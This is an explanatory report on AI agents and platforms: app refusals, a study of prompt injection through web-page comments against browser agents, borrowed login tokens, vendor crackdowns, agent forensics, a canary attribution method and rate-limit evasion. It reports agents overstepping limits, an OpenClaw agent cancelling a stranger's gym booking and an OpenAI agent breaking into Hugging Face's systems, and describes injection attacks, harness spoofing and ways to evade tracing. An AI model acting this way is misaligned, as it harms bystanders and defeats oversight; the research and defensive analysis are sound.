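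GeekPark also sees a commercial pattern in which companies that depend on people spending time in their apps tended to refuse, while those that mainly want orders tended to wait. The online retailer JD.com, for example, had not refused. The pattern is suggestive, but a company missing from the list may not have decided yet.

What the companies accept elsewhere is a better clue to their motives. *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀* (符, 2026) reports that WeChat began letting developers authorise AI to use their services inside WeChat in June 2026, and that Meituan was among the first to test this. Meituan then refused ByteDance's assistant. It was evidently willing to take orders from an agent through a route it had agreed to. But the two routes also differ in security, because a developer can limit an authorised service more precisely than it can limit taps on a screen.

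ByteDance now lets the assistant into apps whose developers have not replied, and it chooses which apps to start with based on its own assessment of risk. This access would come close to an official interface if the developers had agreed to it, but ByteDance is treating their silence as approval. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days. Their refusals rely on ByteDance for enforcement and don't bind any other company's agent.

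### Web pages that redirect a logged-in agent

Even if a shop or app accepts an agent, the agent might take actions that its user never wanted. Shapira and colleagues studied how text on a web page can take over a user's agent. This is the prompt injection problem described earlier for messages, but a browser agent reads whatever strangers have posted on the pages it visits, including reviews, comments and advertisements.

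The researchers built a website about European cities where visitors could leave comments. Acting as attackers, they posted comments containing instructions for agents, then asked each agent to do something harmless, such as summarise the page. They wrote the instructions to sound helpful, for example by claiming that the page was out of date and that a better summary required a visit to another site. An agent given a loosely worded task has to plan its own steps, so it can mistake such a comment for part of the task.

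They described nine kinds of attack. Four take information by switching on the camera or microphone, reading private data, stealing passwords or copying files from the computer. Another makes the agent act in the user's name. Two stop the agent from finishing its task, by persuading it to quit or by trapping it in a loop. The other two send the agent to a site the attacker has chosen or make it give the user a false answer.

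The demonstrations show that the damage depends heavily on where the browser runs. Do Browser, working in the user's everyday browser, joined a video call with the camera and microphone on, because the user had previously allowed the calling site to use them. It also revealed a saved Facebook password and sent it to the attackers' server, and posted a confession of theft on Twitter. The researchers used test accounts for these attacks. Browser Use started without the user's logins but could reach the computer's files, and it sent one to the attackers.

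The remote browsers exposed less but were still vulnerable. OpenOperator refreshed a page until it crashed. OpenAI's Operator followed a false notice to the BBC's website, and another time it gave the user a summary about New York City that was unrelated to the page.

The researchers ran each attack 20 times against Browser Use with each of several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks that stopped the agent or sent it to another site succeeded 90–100% of the time, and attacks that copied files or posted on social media succeeded 80–100% of the time. With only 20 runs, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The researchers also sometimes reworded the more complex attacks to make them work, so the rates don't measure how often a first attempt would succeed.

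These figures come from one agent, running models that newer ones have since replaced, on a website the researchers controlled, so they can't be applied to Comet or to the agents of late 2026. The finding that ordinary browser security doesn't address this kind of attack is likely to hold for longer. Browsers guard against malicious code, but in this attack the agent reads a sentence and then uses powers the user has legitimately given it.

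OpenAI's Operator was considerably harder to misuse. OpenAI had trained its model against such attacks, and the agent usually asked for confirmation before submitting anything. It posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name only after the user said they were going for coffee and asked it to handle the task "end-to-end". Confirmation therefore helps, but users tend to want an agent so that they don't have to approve each step. It also helps less when an action looks harmless, such as opening another page for more information.

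Among other defences, Shapira and colleagues propose a second model that checks each action before the agent takes it. This model would see only the user's original task and the proposed action, not the page, so a hostile comment there could not influence it directly.

They also propose that agents log sensitive actions and alert the user to them. The log would cover file access, redirections, posted comments, browser crashes and anything the agent does while logged in. It would not stop an attack, but it would help someone reconstruct one. To show why the agent acted, the log would also need to preserve the text the agent had read, because the entry for a posted comment looks the same whether the user requested the comment or a stranger's text prompted it.

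The researchers suggest an "agent-origin protocol" for websites, which would work much like a user-agent string. Each agent would announce itself with a unique identifier and its type. A site could then label what the agent posts, moderate it more strictly or ask for further verification. Agent makers, browser makers and websites would have to agree on a standard, and makers would need a reason to follow it. Perplexity had little reason to identify its assistant to Amazon, which had already said it would not let the assistant in.

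## Agents that use borrowed login tokens and undocumented endpoints

An agent can act as a website's customer without opening a page if it has a copy of the secret that the site issued when the customer logged in. It uses the secret to send requests straight to the site's servers.

### What a login produces

A web server handles each request separately and doesn't remember who sent the last one. To save people from typing a password for every page, a site typically works like this:

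1. The user submits a password, and perhaps a second code from a phone.
2. The server checks them, generates a long random string called a session token, and stores it alongside the name of the account.
3. The server sends the token to the browser, usually as a login cookie like Amazon's, and the browser attaches it to every later request.
4. For each request, the server looks up the token, finds the account, and does whatever that account may do.

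The server checks the password and any phone code at login. After that, it identifies the user mainly by the token, so anyone with a copy can use the account without the password or code. Some sites add further checks, such as asking for the password again before changing the account's email address.

A token issued to a registered program has narrower powers than a session token. Under OAuth, the standard described earlier, the platform can identify which program received the token and refuses requests that go beyond what the user approved. A session token normally has no such limit, because the platform issued it to a person. An agent holding one could delete an appointment from its user's calendar even if the user had only asked it to list today's appointments.

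OAuth doesn't always prove which program is using a token, though. A program on a company's server can hide the secret that identifies it, but one that people install on their computers can't, because users can inspect their copies. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer pointed out that Google publishes the identifier and secret of Gemini CLI, its open-source program for using Gemini models, in the program's source code. Another program can present the same details and receive a token meant for Gemini CLI.

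### Addresses built for the platform's own apps

When someone opens a social network in a browser, the page usually fetches their messages and posts from separate addresses on the platform's servers, called endpoints. An endpoint is undocumented if the platform built it for its own website or app and never published instructions for outsiders. Programmers can often work out how to use one by looking at the requests their own browser sends. They can then write a function that sends the same request and give it to an agent as a tool, with a description that helps the language model choose when to use it.

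The open-source library linkedin-api uses an ordinary member's login to send requests to Voyager, the internal service that supplies data to LinkedIn's website. A program can use the library to search profiles or send messages without LinkedIn's approval.

An agent can work faster by calling undocumented endpoints than by reading screenshots, because the answers arrive as structured text. But the platform can change these endpoints at any time, since it never promised outsiders that they would keep working.

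A direct request can also do things the website's buttons don't allow. Willison quotes a message in which an OpenClaw agent told its user that an Australian gym-booking site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent had tested this by cancelling the spot of the first person on the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth to third. The site was at fault for the missing check, but the agent had taken away a stranger's place. If it used its user's login, the site's records would show the cancellation under the user's account.

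### Anthropic and Google as the platforms

An agent also needs access to a language model, and in early 2026 this put two model vendors, Anthropic and Google, in the position of the platform. Both sell subscriptions at a flat monthly price, such as $200 for Anthropic's Max plan and $250 for Google's AI Ultra. Subscribers can use the models in the vendor's own programs, including the coding tools Claude Code from Anthropic and Antigravity from Google. For other programs, the vendors offer API keys that identify the customer, who is charged for the amount of text the model processes.

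Many subscribers instead ran OpenClaw, or the open-source coding agent OpenCode, on the login token from their subscription, which could save them a lot of money. One user quoted by VentureBeat said a month of Claude Code could easily have cost more than $1,000 at API prices.

Anthropic acted first. At about 02:20 UTC on 9 January 2026, its servers began rejecting subscription tokens sent by other programs, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, an account by a developer who used Claude Code daily. The error message said the credential was "only authorized for use with Claude Code". OpenCode had been labelling its requests so that Anthropic's server accepted them as Claude Code's. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness" (a harness is the program that connects a model to its tools).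 Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically banned some accounts. Shihipar called the bans an error and said the company was reversing them.

Anthropic then revised its documentation to say that using a subscription token "in any other product, tool, or service" would break its terms. After an outcry, it said nothing was changing (Engineer's Codex, *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*). OpenCode still removed support for Claude subscriptions, citing "anthropic legal requests". Engineer's Codex traces the underlying rule to February 2024, so Anthropic seems not to have enforced it for almost two years.

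Google went further in February and suspended subscribers. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote that a "massive increase in malicious usage of the Antigravity backend" had degraded the service for other customers, and that Google had needed to shut off access quickly. According to VentureBeat, which quoted the post on 23 February, Mohan also acknowledged that some of these users hadn't known they were breaking the terms, and he promised them a way to regain access.

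In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a Google customer who had waited three weeks posted the support staff's reply. It said that using the customer's login in OpenClaw fell under a "zero tolerance policy" and that Google could not lift the suspension. On 27 February, however, the Antigravity team announced that it was readmitting everyone it had recently restricted for using third-party tools. The statement, which DeepakNess (2026) reproduces in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw*, kept the ban on using an Antigravity login in such tools. Google recommended an API key instead. Google's *Gemini CLI*, a page of terms and privacy notices, now gives OpenClaw as an example of a violation.

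### Anthropic's changes from April to October

On Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover third-party tools (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). Subscribers could keep using them by paying separately, through an API key or a pay-as-you-go option called "extra usage". Anthropic also gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*.

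The increase was steep for some people. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an affected subscriber who admitted to being a demanding user put the cost of running a personal assistant at $25–$50 a day.

In May, Anthropic announced a new monthly credit that subscribers could spend in outside tools. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported the plan on the 14th. Anthropic paused its planned changes on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says "third-party app usage" still counts towards a subscription's ordinary limits for now.

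However, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reported in July that Pi, another coding agent, charged Claude use to "extra usage" and displayed a warning to that effect. Anthropic's notice doesn't define a third-party app, so the notice may have applied to only some of these apps.

As of October, the rules in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* are stricter than the June notice suggests. Outside developers may not offer a Claude login in their own applications, send requests through a subscriber's plan on the subscriber's behalf, or collect and store session tokens. Users may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even if another company hosts it for them.

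Google's position on the equivalent case is less clear. In *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print) from a third-party developer*, a developer asked on Google's forum for an official answer about a tool that runs Google's own program and reads its output but never accesses the login token.

On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers can spend the credits through an API key, so the subscription now covers some use through an official interface.

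### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's first explanation in January was technical. Shihipar said unauthorized harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose. A company's own program can report errors and usage data in a form the company expects, but another program may send none of this and produce traffic that looks abnormal. Users may also blame the model when something goes wrong.

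By April, Anthropic had shifted its emphasis to capacity. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," Cherny said, adding that the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API. An agent can use more capacity than a person because it can run all night without the pauses people take to read and think.

The capacity argument fits Anthropic's behaviour better. From April it let subscribers keep using outside programs if they paid more, but paying more doesn't supply the missing diagnostic data. Google also described its problem mainly as load, but Mohan's post gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much of the slowdown these users caused.

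Competition may also have played a part. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, joined OpenAI in mid-February, shortly before the dispute over Google's suspensions became public. According to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*, he said the timing of Anthropic's April change was no coincidence. But his move can't explain Anthropic's January block, which came earlier. Meanwhile, OpenAI courted the same users. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, said in January that OpenCode would work with OpenAI to let people use their OpenAI subscriptions inside OpenCode. A vendor can evidently choose to allow this use, at least while it is trying to win customers.

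### The subscribers' objections

Some subscribers couldn't see why it mattered which program they used, since they had already paid for a set allowance. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, one argued that the same limit applied whether the requests came from OpenClaw or Antigravity, and compared the suspensions to cutting off a home's internet because the household used the wrong access points.

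The vendors' best answer is that a flat price depends on most customers using less than their full allowance. Anthropic states in its rules that its advertised limits "assume ordinary, individual usage". This assumption is a reasonable basis for a price, but subscribers could fairly expect a company to state it prominently when selling them the allowance.

Others had assumed that a working login meant permission. One forum user asked why Google would let the login go through if it wasn't allowed. Another compared OpenClaw to an outside email program that connects to Gmail. Google supports outside email programs, which weakens the analogy, but an ordinary customer could easily miss the difference. One subscriber said OpenClaw had switched to the Antigravity login as a fallback without being asked. If so, the agent's maker shares responsibility for that breach of Google's terms.

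The complaints about how Google enforced its rules are harder to answer. The customer who started the forum thread *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning* said Google cut off access with no email or grace period but kept charging for the subscription. Google Cloud's support staff sent people to Google One, which sent them back. Other customers in the thread reported similar treatment. Google's later promise of "clear steps" for restoring an account suggests the process had been inadequate.

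Some of Google's customers also defended it. One wrote that the terms clearly reserved subscriptions for official tools and required API keys for everything else. Another, who manages customer data on Google's systems, felt better protected because the company had acted quickly. In January, a developer gave Anthropic some credit for restraint, calling its error message "the gentlest it could've been" compared with closing accounts or billing people retroactively.

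Google had a legitimate interest in protecting its service, but it could have blocked the tokens and sent users an explanation. Anthropic did roughly that for most users in January with an error message. Suspending an account makes more sense when someone persists after a warning.

### Stolen and cancelled tokens

A user who gives an agent a login token also has to trust every program that handles it. Xygeni, a security company, found two publishers on npm distributing working clones of Claude Code that secretly sent users' traffic through attackers' servers. Xygeni's *FauxCode When Your Reverse-Engineered Claude Code Quietly Routes Through the Attacker* reports that one clone also installed a digital certificate, which can let whoever controls such a server read encrypted traffic, including the user's prompts and login token.

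The harm a thief can do with a stolen token depends on what it gives access to. A thief might use up the user's allowance with a token limited to a model subscription, but could read order histories or private messages with a session token from an online shop or email account. Deleting the token from the user's computer doesn't stop the thief, because the stolen copy works until it expires or the platform cancels it.

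Cancelling a registered program's token cuts off only that program. A borrowed token is harder to cancel without affecting the user. If the agent copied a cookie from the user's browser, the agent and the browser share one session, so ending it logs the user out too. Some sites only let users log out of every device at once.

Borrowed OAuth tokens cause a similar problem, because the platform issued them to its own program. The subscriber whose OpenClaw had fallen back on the Antigravity login responded by removing Antigravity, the legitimate program, from the account's list of connected apps. In *Issue with Antigravity Account Suspension due to OpenClaw/OAuth usage*, another suspended user revoked the permissions and deleted the local files.

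The user can lose more when the platform is the one that cancels access. Google's support staff said that the suspension for using OpenClaw covered Antigravity, Gemini CLI and anything else that relied on the same private interface. Some users claimed they had lost their entire Google account, and DeepakNess relays one person's claim that this happened after they connected only Gmail to OpenClaw. Mohan wrote, in a post that HEAL Security reproduced, that the Antigravity block left users' other Google services "unaffected". These accounts conflict, and Google has published nothing that would settle individual cases. On 26 February, OpenClaw's developers added a warning to the plugin that connects it to Gemini CLI, advising people not to use a "mission-critical account".

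## What the logs no longer show, and how agents are traced

Suppose the agent that was asking a supplier to change a delivery instead sends the supplier a threat from its user's WhatsApp number. The user says the agent wrote it. An investigator can look for evidence at WhatsApp, on the user's machine, and with the agent maker and the model vendor, but much of it disappears within weeks.

### Four records of one message

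The threat is still on the supplier's phone but probably not on WhatsApp's servers. According to WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company deletes messages from its servers once they are delivered and keeps undelivered messages, encrypted, for up to 30 days. It also collects the times when an account sends and receives messages, along with IP addresses, app versions and device identifiers. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is working on reporting messages on Desktop*, the supplier can send WhatsApp the threat by reporting that message, while reporting the contact sends the five most recent messages.

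Police can obtain more. WhatsApp says in its *Guide for Law Enforcement* that it will preserve an account's records for 90 days during an official criminal investigation, while it waits for formal legal process. According to Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities*, US law then requires a subpoena for basic details such as a name, an email address and recent login addresses, a court order for message headers, and a search warrant for the content of messages. A warrant still can't recover a threat if WhatsApp deleted the message when it was delivered.

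The user's machine normally holds far more. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed a February 2026 version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. The richest source was the conversation transcript, which contained what the user wrote, each tool the agent used, the tool's exact input, and the result. An investigator could therefore expect to find the text of the threat and the exchange that led to it.

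That version deleted its separate running logs after 24 hours, but a deleted conversation stayed on the disk under a new file name. OpenClaw has since moved transcripts into a database. According to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, it archives ordinary conversations after 30 days without activity. It also keeps a compressed copy of any conversation the user deletes, with no time limit by default, though it may remove old copies once the agent's files exceed 10 gigabytes. It removes the sessions of isolated scheduled tasks from its store after only 24 hours, so a threat sent by a nightly task could leave much less evidence.

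The model vendor's logs may contain the threat too. OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default to monitor abuse. Anthropic deletes them within 30 days, but it keeps them for up to two years if its classifiers flag a breach of its usage policy, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

Some business customers have agreements under which the vendor keeps no prompts or responses. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests (Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026)). In August, OpenAI instead previewed a system meant to catch such misuse without keeping the customer's text (OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026)). *FALC* (2026), a guide to the evidence that AI systems leave behind, notes that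 vendors typically keep usage and billing records even under these agreements. Those records could show that an account called a model at the relevant time, but not what the request contained.

OpenClaw's developers supply the program but don't run it, so the conversation doesn't normally pass through them. A company that runs agents on its own servers could have a record of the whole session.

| Who holds the record | What it contains about the threat | How long it lasts | Who can obtain it |
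|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | The account, the time, and connection and device data. The text only if someone reports it | Delivered text is gone at once. WhatsApp preserves account records for 90 days at the request of police | Police, through legal process |
| The user's machine | The text, the user's instructions, the agent's tool calls and their results | Often months. Some logs and scheduled sessions last about a day | The user, police who seize the machine, or a court that orders the user to produce it |
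| The agent maker | Normally nothing for OpenClaw, possibly everything for a hosted agent | The agent maker decides | The agent maker's staff, or police and courts through legal process |
| The model vendor | The text that went to the model and its reply, under the account that made the call | Usually up to 30 days, longer if flagged, nothing under some business agreements | The vendor's abuse staff, or police and courts through legal process |

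If the supplier waits six weeks before going to the police, the vendor's copy will probably be gone. The best surviving evidence of what the agent did will then be on the suspect's computer.

### Person or agent, and on whose instruction

WhatsApp's records can connect the threat to the user's number and perhaps to the agent's linked device. As with the message about Tuesday, they can't show whether a person or a model wrote it. Traffic that looks automated is also weak evidence that a model wrote a particular message.

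The transcript is better evidence, but an investigator could misread it. OpenClaw can hand part of a job to a temporary second agent, called a subagent. In the subagent's transcript, instructions from the main agent are labeled "user". Someone who read only that file might conclude that a person had ordered the threat. Gruber and Hilgert explain how to link the two transcripts, and how to use the history of scheduled tasks to find actions that no user message prompted. They sort actions into those the user directly ordered, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous order, those it started on its own, and those whose origin nobody can determine.

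The transcript also doesn't prove what the user knew. With some models, OpenClaw records the agent's tool use but doesn't display it in the chat, so the user may have seen only a confirmation that the agent had contacted the supplier.

Showing that outside text caused the agent to act is even harder. If a web page contained hidden instructions, the transcript may include the page in the agent's tool results. But OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the complete text it assembled for the model at each step. The agent's memory files may also have changed since the agent acted, and the transcript doesn't record changes the user made to them in another program.

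The record of the model's reasoning is also incomplete, because the vendors of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries of it. Repeating the experiment may not show what caused the threat either, since a model can respond differently to the same input. An investigator could find a hostile sentence in the transcript and still be unable to prove that it was the cause.

### Tracing an agent whose owner is unknown

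If the phone number is registered in the user's real name, the investigator can trace it to the user and then to their computer. OpenClaw stores its credentials for the model vendor on that computer, and they identify the account the investigator should ask the vendor about. If the number is a throwaway, the investigator can't trace it to the user in the first place.

Investigators usually have to identify an account when they request records. Twilio's *Law Enforcement Requests Guidelines*, for example, require police to provide a phone number or account identifier and the period they are interested in. A model vendor may have the whole conversation behind a threat, but the investigator doesn't know which vendor to ask or which account to name.

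In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff detected the attack and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, the source became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

The paper, first published in May 2026, calls the missing ability "agent attribution" and defines it as determining, from an observed interaction with an agent, who is responsible for deploying it. Its researchers, most of them at Ben-Gurion University, propose a way to find the vendor account behind the agent:

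1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority puts a marker, which the researchers call a canary, into something the agent will read. In a reply about an order, it could be an invented reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the marker.
3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to every participating vendor.
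4. Each vendor searches the text that its models received during that window and identifies the matching accounts. It can then warn or suspend an account itself, or give the authority a list of candidates.

The signal has to be sent into the agent because only the vendor can connect a session to an account. A watermark in the model's output could at best show which model wrote a threat, and thousands of customers may use that model.

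If the agent accepts messages, the authority can reply to it. Otherwise the authority has to guess which sites or people the agent will visit next and place markers there. A wrong guess produces no match, so it doesn't implicate anyone.

Tracing an agent through the supplier's reply may fail with OpenClaw, because its sender approval could keep the reply from the model even if it reaches the linked device. This method also can't trace an agent that sends one threat and then stops reading messages.

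### Markers that survive rewriting

An exact code works only if it reaches the model intact. A voice agent may mishear it, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it on. A user who wants to hide can also have a program rewrite all incoming text.

For these cases, the researchers use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page. A single property is too common to identify anyone, so the authority secretly picks *k* properties at random from a list of *n*. The vendor reports a match if it detects at least *m* of them. In the main conversation test, *n* was 30, *k* was 5 and *m* was 3.

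To escape in that test, someone would have to remove at least three of the five properties without knowing which five. If they removed 15 of the 30 properties from everything the agent read, and every removal worked, they would escape half the time. To be certain of escaping, they would have to remove 28. The researchers also choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so that removing them makes the agent less useful.

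They tested the method in three settings:

- **Conversations.** A small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, generated 200,000 conversations of twelve turns each. To mark a conversation, the researchers had a model rewrite some of the human side's messages to show the chosen properties.
- **Web pages.** The researchers marked 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones.
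- **Hacking challenges.** An agent tried to break into 15 deliberately vulnerable websites, some of which carried markers.

Exact codes worked very well when nobody was trying to remove them. The search recovered every code placed in a conversation or planted in the hacking challenges. On web pages, the best-placed visible codes reached the model more than 60% of the time, even when another language model had first extracted the page's content.

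The results for properties were more mixed. In the table, *k* is 5 throughout, and *m* is 3 for conversations and 4 for the other two settings.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | After general rewriting | After rewriting by someone who knows the list of properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
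| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages held up best because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text. Conversations, the setting closest to the supplier's case, held up worst against an informed opponent. Using more properties improved detection. With nine properties and a threshold of four, the vendor detected 99.4% of marked conversations when nobody interfered and 47% after an informed opponent rewrote them.

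In a test with nine properties, the rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and removed over a quarter of their names and numbers. An opponent could instead discard every conversation that contained too many of the listed properties. But under one strict setting, this also discarded 84% of ordinary conversations, which would severely disrupt a scam that depends on answering its victims.

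Some of these figures may be too favourable. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text, and the researchers did not control for length. They also chose the detector's sensitivity for the hacking challenges after seeing the results, and measured false matches in those challenges on only 150 sessions. The conversations were synthetic, and no vendor tried the method on its live logs.

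### Accusing the wrong person

At a false-match rate of 1.5%, about 150 unrelated conversations would match by chance if a vendor had 10,000 active during the time window. A stricter setting, with nine properties and a threshold of six, would reduce that to about 20, but it detected only 79% of the marked conversations. The researchers therefore describe the output as a ranked list for staff to review before anyone acts on it. A long random code is much stronger evidence because it almost never matches by chance.

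Even a correct match can point to the wrong person. If the supplier posts the code in a group chat, several members' agents may read it. Someone who pastes the supplier's message into a chatbot to ask how to reply also leaves the code in a vendor's log. A thief who uses a stolen API key leaves the code under the key owner's account. An agent maker that buys model access for all its customers may appear to the vendor as a single account.

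An investigator can reduce these risks by checking whether the original threat also came from the matched account, if the vendor still has the earlier prompts and responses. That would be much better evidence than the marker alone, though it wouldn't rule out a stolen key or a hostile web page that had hijacked the agent. Whether the account holder is legally responsible for the threat is a separate question.

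### Where there is nothing to search

A model that runs on the user's own hardware leaves no vendor log. The researchers exclude this case, arguing that people who want a capable agent, including criminals, tend to rely on hosted models. This argument is more convincing for sophisticated hacking than for harassment. The model that wrote the study's test conversations is small enough to run on a good home computer.

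Vendors also have to cooperate. The protocol assumes that they process authorised requests honestly, but an authority that doesn't know which vendor an agent uses would have to ask all of them. If one refuses, finding no match at the others proves little, because the agent may have used the one that refused.

Log deletion hinders a search for the marker less than a search for the original threat. The authority chooses when to place the marker, so it can ask for a search within hours, well before a 30-day retention period ends. The search could still fail if the vendor has agreed to keep no text. The researchers suggest briefly storing the data needed to detect properties, but customers who pay for zero retention might object.

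The method also intrudes on privacy. The vendor has to scan the sessions of everyone active during the window, although the authority doesn't see the unrelated ones. The researchers want vendors to accept requests only from authorised bodies, log each request and review it before acting. These safeguards are essential because the same technique could identify people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a government could place a marker on a dissident website and ask vendors whose agents had read it.

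### The record on the user's own machine

Comparing the four records also supports an argument for agents that people run themselves. Of the four parties, only the user is likely to have, in one place, the instruction, the agent's actions and much of the text the agent read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers log roughly this combination, along with the agent's reasoning, and let users inspect it. OpenClaw's transcripts already contain most of this information, whereas WhatsApp has little beyond the account, the time and the device.

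OpenClaw itself only adds to transcripts, but the user, who may be the suspect, controls the database and could alter it with another program. Gruber and Hilgert note that a tool call that appears in the running logs but not in the transcript can indicate tampering, though those logs may last only a day. An entry that incriminates the user is easier to believe than one that clears them, since few people would forge evidence against themselves.

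*Right to History* (2026) distinguishes between knowing what an agent did and being able to prove it to others, and argues that existing agent software does too little to make such proof possible. A common technique for this is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and breaks the chain. A user who regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with someone independent can't rebuild the whole chain later without being noticed.

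However, a hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged, and it protects false entries along with true ones. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself, and the hash chain detected none of them. To show that an agent did not do something, the user needs independent records that would have captured the action, or a checkpoint that every action must pass through.

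OpenClaw's built-in audit log doesn't meet that standard. It keeps entries for 30 days and holds no message text. It records message activity and who started a task only if the user turns those features on. OpenClaw's *Audit history* warns that the "absence of a row proves nothing", since a crash or a full queue can lose entries and some messages bypass the log. It advises anyone who needs a complete archive to send the data to an external system.

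In the supplier's case, outside records could fill part of this gap. The supplier's phone has the threat and the time it arrived, WhatsApp collects the times at which the account sent messages, and the model vendor may have the prompt and the reply. The user's transcript is much more credible if it agrees with all of these records. If WhatsApp's records show a message that appears in neither the transcript nor the user's own chats, at least one of the two is incomplete. The vendor usually keeps its copy for no more than 30 days, so someone has to compare the records soon after the threat.

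## How rate limits and abuse detection are weakened

Besides investigating complaints, platforms try to stop abuse as it happens by limiting how fast anyone can act and looking for accounts that behave strangely. Both methods rely on assumptions about how people use their accounts, and an agent on an unofficial interface can violate those assumptions even when its user means no harm.

### What a rate limit counts

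Many rate limits work as a "token bucket". The tokens are counters, unrelated to login tokens. The platform gives an account a bucket that holds up to *B* tokens and adds new ones at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. Each action uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the platform refuses or delays the action.

In a period *t*, the account can use at most the *B* tokens it had saved plus the *rt* tokens that arrive in the meantime, so it can take at most *B* + *rt* actions. *B* limits the size of a burst, and *r* limits the long-run pace. If *B* is 40 and *r* is 60 an hour, someone who has been away for a while can send 40 messages at once and then one a minute, for a total of at most 100 in the first hour and 1,480 in the first day.

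A platform can give a bucket to each program, account, device or internet address, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a platform caps a registered program at 1,000 actions an hour in total. If 500 people use the program, they get an average of two actions an hour each. If the same people instead run the same agent through their personal accounts, each with the bucket just described, the agent can take 60 actions an hour in every account without reaching any account's limit. The total is 30,000 actions an hour, thirty times the program's cap.

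People rarely use their full allowance, and they don't all act at the same moment, so the 500 users would be unlikely to take 30,000 actions an hour by hand, even though the platform would have served them. But if copies of one agent all start a scheduled task at nine o'clock, their 500 full buckets allow 20,000 actions at once. A faulty update that made every copy repeat a failed request would have a similar effect. The platform can slow down a registered program by changing one setting, but to slow down these copies it would first have to work out which 500 accounts are running the same agent.

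Counting requests by internet address would catch agents that share a server in a data centre. It would miss agents running in 500 homes, and it could block an office or mobile network where many customers share one address. Counting by device allows more requests than counting by account, because a phone with four linked devices gets five separate allowances. Platforms therefore tend to need several limits at once.

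### How researchers listed 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts

The WhatsApp app checks which of a user's contacts have accounts by sending phone numbers from the user's address book to WhatsApp's server. The same request works for strangers' numbers. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues at the University of Vienna and SBA Research tested how many numbers the server would let them check.

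The researchers built their program on whatsmeow, an open-source, reverse-engineered web client like Baileys, instead of using the official app. They linked it to five WhatsApp accounts by QR code, as OpenClaw's users do. They used a single university server and didn't try to disguise what they were doing.

The Vienna researchers generated every plausible mobile number in 245 countries, then cut the list from 646 billion to 63 billion, mainly by working out which ranges Austria and Indonesia use. Each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second, so five sessions could check more than 100 million an hour. In 2021, a team that automated the official app needed 34 days to check 50.5 million American numbers, which the Vienna setup could have checked in about 25 minutes.

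Between December 2024 and April 2025, the researchers found about 3.5 billion accounts. They could also retrieve the public encryption keys and a list of linked devices for nearly all of these accounts, as well as the profile picture and "about" text if the owner had made them public. WhatsApp never blocked the server. It imposed one temporary ban, which the researchers attributed to their own error. They deleted the data before publishing.

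A rate limit can also fail because it counts the wrong thing. Each of their queries contained 50,000 phone numbers, so a session checking 7,000 numbers a second needed to send only about one query every seven seconds. Only a very strict limit on queries would have stopped them, even though each query covered more people than almost anyone knows.

Meta was slow to respond. The researchers first reported in September 2024 that these endpoints had little or no rate limiting. In April 2025 they reported that they had listed accounts on a large scale. Meta closed that report as "not applicable", and the researchers reopened it. Meta asked for a meeting on 30 August, five days before the researchers planned to publish. It then cooperated closely, and the researchers helped confirm that the fixes worked by early October 2025.

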